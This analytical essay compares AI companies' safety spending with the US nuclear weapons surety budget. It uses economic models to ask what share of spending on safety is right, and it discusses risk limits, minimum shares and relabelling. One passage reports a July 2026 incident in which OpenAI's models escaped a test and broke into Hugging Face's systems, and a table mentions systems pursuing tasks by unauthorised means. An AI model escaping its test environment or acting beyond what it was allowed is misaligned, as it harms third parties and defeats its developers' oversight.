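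Competition can make a company spend less on safety than it would like. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes a sensible choice for itself and all end up worse off. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that a developer expects the others to carry on even if it slows down, and thinks that if it continues, it may at least be safer than they are.

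Harm to outsiders makes the problem worse. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is then worth $50 million a year to society. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard is worth only $5 million a year to the developer, so the developer would save money by leaving it out. Adding the safeguard would save the developer money only if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

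This comparison makes governments look better than they were, though. The two worst US accidents contaminated ground in Spain and Greenland, where people bore risks they had not chosen. The armed services had no commercial rivals, but they were competing with the Soviet Union and often put readiness ahead of safety. Officials waited about a decade before they began to fix the older bombs. Weaver quotes official assurances that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible", which gave the public too much confidence in the weapons. A single owner that pays for accidents can still neglect safety if it believes they won't happen.

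AI companies have some commercial reasons to be careful. *Radical Optionality* says there is some merit in the view that competition encourages safe products. This is most plausible when an unsafe product would harm the customer. A business will probably drop an AI supplier whose agent deletes the business's records, but it has much less reason to do so if the agent does its job perfectly while damaging a stranger's records.

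The law could move more of that cost back to the developer. Hatz describes research on nuclear power as a model, because nuclear law often makes the plant operator responsible for accidents, caps its liability and requires it to carry insurance. In the example above, if the law made the developer pay for half of the damage, the safeguard would be worth $25 million to the developer, well above its cost.

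More spending on safety does not always reduce risk. Hatz summarises a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because developers feel able to release immature systems sooner. Something similar could happen in a weapons programme if safer warheads encouraged commanders to put more of them on alert, but the temptation is stronger for a company that earns money from every release.

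A low safety share might therefore have different causes at a weapons programme and an AI company. The programme's owner, which expects to pay for most accidents, might have judged that low spending is enough, while the company might spend little because it expects someone else to bear the costs.

### Accident, theft and war

Surety protects against accidents and unauthorised use, but not against a war that a president orders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on human decisions. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, such as the Cuban missile crisis, largely to misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations.

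Nobody can reliably say how much of the total risk comes from accidents and how much from war. War very likely accounts for more, because an accident would usually involve a few weapons while a war could involve hundreds. Mello used this imbalance to attack spending on safer warheads, calling it irrational to maximise safety in one part of a complex system of risks.

These risks are less separate than he claimed. Leaders might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack, and an unauthorised launch could start a war by itself, so surety also prevents some wars. But diplomats and political leaders do most of the work of avoiding a deliberate war, and the safety counts don't include their budgets. If accidents and unauthorised use made up a tenth of all nuclear risk, a surety programme that halved them would lower the total by only 5 percent.

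AI safety covers different dangers than nuclear safety does. Among the worst possibilities, for example, Jones distinguishes a person using AI to do something terrible, such as designing a virus, from the AI itself causing the disaster. The table matches the main nuclear risks with the nearest AI ones.

| Nuclear risk | Nearest AI risk | Does nuclear surety address it? | Does AI safety work address it? |
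|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon explodes in a crash or fire | A system does harm by mistake, such as deleting files | Yes | Yes |
| A thief or disloyal crew member uses a weapon | Someone steals a model, or a customer gets round its refusals | Yes | Yes |
| **No close equivalent** | A system pursues a task by means that nobody authorised | No | Yes |
| Leaders launch because of a false warning | Leaders act on a false warning from an AI system | Only in part | Only in part |
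| A president orders a nuclear attack | A government or company deliberately uses its own AI to harm others | No | Only in part |

The two sides of the second row differ greatly in scale. Only the president can authorise the use of a US nuclear weapon, so the people responsible for surety can treat everyone else as unauthorised. An AI company sells access to millions of people and has to work out which of their requests to refuse. Jones asks whether anyone could keep the nuclear button from being pressed if eight billion people had access to it.

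In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which belongs in the third row. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European Union's AI regulators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

The incident was like an accident because OpenAI did not intend it, and like unauthorised use because the models went beyond what OpenAI had allowed. In the nuclear case, though, the unauthorised user is a person and the weapon is an object, whereas here the models were both the user and the weapon. The incident also harmed another company, and a developer may not have to pay in full for that kind of damage.

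In this respect, an AI agent is more like a crew member than a warhead, because it has skills and access that it might misuse. The nuclear programme deals with that danger through personnel screening, guards and the two-person rule. Panda recommends similar screening for people who operate powerful AI systems in sensitive settings, and the July incident suggests that the agents need monitoring too. The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced afterwards does much the same job as the second person under the two-person rule.

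Most spending on the nuclear equivalent of AI monitoring goes to ordinary wages, and none of it is in the Surety Technology line. Comparing an AI company's monitoring costs with that line therefore means comparing the cost of supervision with the cost of designing safeguards such as locks.

### Which counts match?

The Surety Technology line is the closest match to AI safety research because it funds the development of new ways to prevent harm. The percentages also have to be shares of comparable totals, but Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent is a share of the computing power it uses for research, while the nuclear figure of about 0.2 percent is a share of an account that also pays for factories, guards and warhead production.

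A better nuclear total would include only research. If Surety Technology, Assessment Science, and Advanced Simulation and Computing together approximate the research budget, surety's share is 1.7 percent for 2026 and 2.6 percent in the 2027 request. That removes much of the gap with Anthropic's figure. The remaining gap could come from surety research funded under other budget lines, from the difference between counting dollars and counting computing power, or from the greater number of unsolved problems in AI.

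| AI count | Nearest nuclear count | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, as a share of research | Surety Technology, as a share of weapons research | Similar purpose, but one field is mature and the other is not |
| Safety research, safeguards and security | The five lines from surety to guarding, plus the military's guards and personnel screening | Similar purpose, but neither side has a complete figure |
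| All of these, plus evaluation and reliability | All eight lines, including upkeep and assessment | Poor, because both totals include a great deal of work on making the product perform |

The middle row would be the most useful comparison, because it includes watching people and agents as well as inventing safeguards. An AI developer would first have to publish what it spends on monitoring and security, and the Defense Department would have to separate the cost of guarding and screening from ordinary military pay. Until then, only the research shares can be compared, and they give only a rough indication of how much of each field's research is about preventing harm.

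## Would matching the nuclear percentage be the right amount for AI?

Even if an AI developer and the US weapons programme each reported spending 2 percent of their research budgets on comparable safety work, the developer still wouldn't know whether 2 percent was enough. Whether to spend more depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, and the share already spent doesn't measure that.

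### The average dollar and the next one

Suppose a programme spends $20 million a year on safety. The first $10 million pays for a simple lock, which lowers the expected harm (the chance of an accident times the damage it would do) by $100 million a year. The second $10 million pays for a more elaborate lock, which lowers it by another $5 million. The second lock costs twice as much as the harm it prevents, even though the programme as a whole prevents an average of $5.25 of harm per dollar.

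In 1990, nearly half of the US nuclear stockpile still lacked modern electrical protection, which was cheap and dealt with a serious danger. A year later, US officials turned down a fire-resistant pit for the B61 because they judged it very costly for a modest gain. Safety's share of the budget would have been much the same in both years, so it could not have helped officials choose between the two measures.

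### A rule for the best amount

A simple model shows what the right amount depends on. Let *s* be yearly safety spending, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *A* × *s*^(−*a*) the yearly chance of one. The constant *A* is larger for a more dangerous technology. The exponent *a* measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. If *a* is 0.5, a programme has to spend four times as much to halve the risk.

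The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected loss:

*s* + *L* × *A* × *s*^(−*a*).

This total is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

1 = *a* × *L* × *A* × *s*^(−*a* − 1).

Multiplying both sides by *s* gives the rule:

*s* = *a* × *L* × *A* × *s*^(−*a*) = *a* × (remaining expected loss).

The remaining loss is what society can expect to lose after the safety spending takes effect. The best share is the amount the rule gives divided by the programme's total budget, so it depends on the remaining risk, the stakes, how much the risk responds to spending, and the budget. The table applies the rule to two programmes, with *a* at 0.5 and a loss of $10 trillion.

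| | Weapons programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly budget | $27.4 billion | $100 billion |
| Remaining yearly risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Remaining expected loss | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Best safety spending (half of that loss) | $50 million | $5 billion |
| **Best share of the budget** | **0.18%** | **5%** |

All the inputs are invented except the $27.4 billion, which is the 2027 request for the US weapons account. The 0.18 percent happens to be close to the share for Surety Technology, but a different guess about the risk would have given a different share, so the match is no evidence that this budget line is the right size.

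The next table shows what would happen if the AI programme copied a nuclear share instead of following the rule. It uses two shares, 0.18 percent and 27.5 percent. The second is the broadest count for 2026.

| Safety share | Safety spending | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected loss | Harm prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | $0.18 billion | 1 in 190 | $53 billion | $146 |
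| 5% | $5 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $15 billion | $1 |
| 27.5% | $27.5 billion | 1 in 2,300 | $32 billion | $0.08 |

Matching the lower nuclear share would leave out spending that prevents $146 of harm per dollar, while at the higher share the programme's last dollars would each prevent about 8 cents of harm.

The best share to spend on safety also depends on the size of the loss. If a catastrophe cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and nothing else changed, the best amount would rise from $5 billion to about $23 billion, or 23 percent of the budget. If it cost $1 trillion, the best share would be 1.1 percent. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of a $10 trillion loss would also choose 1.1 percent, although 5 percent would be best for society.

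Customers can narrow that gap by paying more for safer AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that will do so because they bear some costs when the AI they use is unsafe. In the model, competition among these businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. Audits and fines raise that investment further without extra funds, but they cut the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption.

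Security economists have a related rule. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more on information security than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without any such spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents. If the AI programme in the example had a 1 percent yearly risk without safety work, its expected loss would be $100 billion and its spending ceiling $37 billion, more than seven times the best amount. The ceiling would rule out very wasteful spending but give little help in choosing a budget.

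The formula for risk is also a simplification. It gives the AI programme a probability above 100 percent if safety spending falls below $5,000 a year, and it assumes that money always helps a little. If money had no effect, *a* would be zero and the recommended spending would also be zero, however great the danger. The developer would then have to reduce the danger some other way, such as not building the system.

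### What one economist calculated

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who sees AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, has tried to work out the best amount for a whole country. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who cares only about their own life and consumption. AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and until then the person can give up some income to make this less likely. At the best level of spending,

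share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

This closely resembles the rule above. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety regulations, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that 1 percent more spending lowers it by 0.01 percent of its size. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

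Jones's fuller model also starts with a 1 percent risk, and assumes that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The best amount to spend in this model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how that figure changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

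| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
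| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The right amount to spend on AI safety is lower if spending is less effective, because much of it is wasted, and also if it is more effective, because a smaller amount is enough. A low safety budget could therefore mean that the work is hopeless or that it is going very well.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP. The answer was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When he allowed a risk of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

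One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing AI's existential risk in 2024. That estimate came from grant databases, so it probably misses most of what AI companies spend on their own research.

Jones's percentages are shares of the national economy, so they can't be compared directly with the share of its spending that a developer devotes to safety. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper in slides titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, which put all US investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP. Spending another 1 percent of GDP on safety would make safety half of the combined total, well above the one-third that Bengio,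 Hinton and their co-authors proposed.

### How far to trust the estimate

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, safety spending costs more than it is worth. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, less than a third of its cost. Even the first dollar spent would reduce risk by only about 40 cents' worth.

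The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but when he calculates the effect of spending, he treats ten years of income as one unit. If so, the model overstates the benefit of each dollar spent on safety by a factor of about ten, and the baseline answer should be zero instead of 15.8 percent. The other percentages in the table would also be too high.

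Much of Jones's conclusion would hold if the risk were larger. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk is 5 percent and the other assumptions stay the same, spending a year's GDP lowers it by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $125,000 a person, more than the $85,000 it costs. Spending a large part of GDP is therefore justified only if the risk is several percent, though Jones presents 1 percent as enough.

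That makes the survey more important, but Lashkari doubts it is reliable. He lists several biases that could distort the answers, including overconfidence and question framing. He also asks where the figure for responsiveness comes from. Jones calls his 0.01 plausible but has no data for it, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research lowers the chance of extinction.

Using a different method, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reach a high figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about such dangers. But they compare risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe, so the 10 percent is what society would give up for a certainty that no research programme can provide.

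Governments have paid far less to prevent extinction from asteroids. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) puts US spending on finding and deflecting asteroids at $3 billion, a generous estimate. She guesses that this spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Among 340 million people, that saves about 4,080 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable value in Jones's model is $7.5 million. If that value were ten times lower, the best amount to spend would be zero even in his original model.

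Low spending on asteroids may be a mistake. Chevalier cites a poll in which only 9 percent of US adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend. She suggests that spending may be low because people don't see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the cost to others, because preventing extinction protects every country, whether or not it paid.

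Another objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's (2025) forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who routinely use the $10 million figure for American lives. That explains Jones's choice of number, but a government that cared equally about lives abroad would still have to compare spending its next dollar on AI safety with spending it on global health.

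It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI development sharply, which he does not expect because AI is too valuable. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. If they are right, much of the cost of safety would come from lost or delayed products, which a research budget would not include.

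### Setting the requirement first

When the US nuclear programme designs a warhead, officials first set a limit on risk, such as one chance in a million of a nuclear detonation in an accident. Engineers then look for a design that meets the limit, and the budget has to cover that design. The share of the budget spent on safety results from this process, so officials don't need to choose it in advance.

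A strict risk limit can be very expensive to meet. In the AI example above, lowering the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would raise safety spending from $5 billion to $20 billion. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take $500 billion, five times the programme's budget. A developer facing that limit would have to find a better method, build something less dangerous or stop, whereas a rule that it spend 5 percent on safety would let it carry on at a risk of 1 in 1,000.

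A limit also does little unless somebody enforces it, as the long delay in fixing the older bombs showed. Peurifoy and his colleague could refuse to sign releases for new weapons, but they had no such power over bombs already in service. An AI regulator might have the same problem if it could block new models but not those already in use.

To work this way, AI developers would first need a clearly defined failure and a limit set by someone else. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, has proposed that independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and that the government cap it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) describes the group's worked example, in which this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Both figures are judgements, and even the lower one is about 400,000 times the nuclear limit of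 one in a million.

The hardest thing to obtain would be an estimate of AI risk that outsiders could trust. Nuclear engineers can heat a capacitor until it fails and measure the temperature, whereas an estimate of AI risk may rely on a survey. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research. It concluded that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

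Forecasts of AI disasters might help. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside body build several AI forecasting systems and let them read each developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters, such as a biological one, over periods of one month to a year. High estimates would trigger regulation before a disaster happened.

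Such forecasts would be hard to check. By the same statistics used for the clean nuclear record, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to confirm that one company's yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000, or 300 years with ten companies. The forecasters would also be built on the kind of models they were assessing, so a shared blind spot could lead several forecasts to agree and all be wrong, just as a shared cause can defeat both links in a warhead. The forecasts would be more useful for spotting a sudden rise in risk than for showing that a model met a strict limit.

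A government could instead regulate what developers do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants developers' published safety frameworks to meet minimum federal standards, with independent checks. It also wants the government to be able to see which advanced models companies use internally. Inspectors wouldn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe to check whether a company had run a required test. But the standards would need regular revision, because a company could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test for.

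### A minimum share

Until developers can estimate their risks, a minimum safety share could at least prevent serious neglect, even if it is inexact. In the AI example, the total cost to society is $15 billion at the best share of 5 percent, about $18 billion at 2 percent and $17 billion at 10 percent. Any minimum between 2 and 10 percent would avoid most of the $53 billion cost of spending only 0.18 percent. Regulators would still need some idea of the risk to find that range, and they can't get it from the nuclear budget.

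A minimum share also leaves companies free to race. In Gan's model, three competing developers each put 5 percent of their computing power into safety research, and the chance that their race ends in catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring all three to raise the share to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on the computing power they use to make AI more capable lowers it to 4.1 percent, because development then takes 69 months instead of 18, which gives safety researchers more time.

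The size of that difference depends on Gan's assumptions. He assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that adding computing power has diminishing returns for the other half, so a fivefold increase in safety computing speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. If safety research depended more on computing power, a minimum share would do better. His broader point, that a company can meet a percentage and still develop dangerous systems faster than researchers learn to control them, doesn't depend on these numbers.

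The timing of the spending matters too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) argues that early safety research is worth more because its results protect every later model. A company could meet a yearly minimum and still put off the most useful work.

### When ordinary work becomes safety work

A company can meet a minimum share by doing more safety research or by relabelling work it already does. Relabelling need not involve lying, because some work, such as instruction training, makes a model both safer and more useful. Regulators can observe how much computing power a company uses, and cloud providers can tell whether the company is training a model or serving customers. But safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, as Gan notes.

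A minimum could also change how safety work is done. If the rule counted computing power, managers might favour large experiments over a small team's careful reasoning, which might be more useful but would barely count towards the minimum. If it counted salaries, they might reclassify product engineers as safety staff. Either rule would make inexpensive solutions unattractive. For example, the Navy made Trident missiles safer by changing the order in which crews loaded them, which added very little to recorded spending.

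The temptation to relabel existing work as safety grows with the cost of complying. Suppose a company with a $100 billion budget spends 8 percent on safety and the law requires 20 percent. Suppose also that moving the extra $12 billion from other work would reduce its profits by $3 billion. If auditors had a one-in-ten chance of catching relabelling, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion to make relabelling more expensive than complying, on average. If the chance were nine in ten, a fine of about $3.3 billion would be enough. Good auditing would therefore matter more than a high minimum.

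Auditing would be easier if companies reported mixed work separately, so that nobody had to decide which part of a project was for safety. Auditors could then examine a sample of the mixed projects. They would still need to use judgement, but a company would find it harder to relabel a quarter of its research as safety work without anyone noticing.

A percentage might be safer as a warning sign than as a legal minimum. If a company kept its definitions fixed and its share fell sharply, investors or regulators could ask why. Some warnings would be false. For example, the broadest US nuclear share falls in the 2027 request even though spending on the lines it counts rises. Publishing the dollar amounts next to the percentage would reveal most such cases. Companies would still have some reason to relabel spending, but much less than under a legal minimum, because explaining a lower figure is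 much easier than moving billions of dollars of research.
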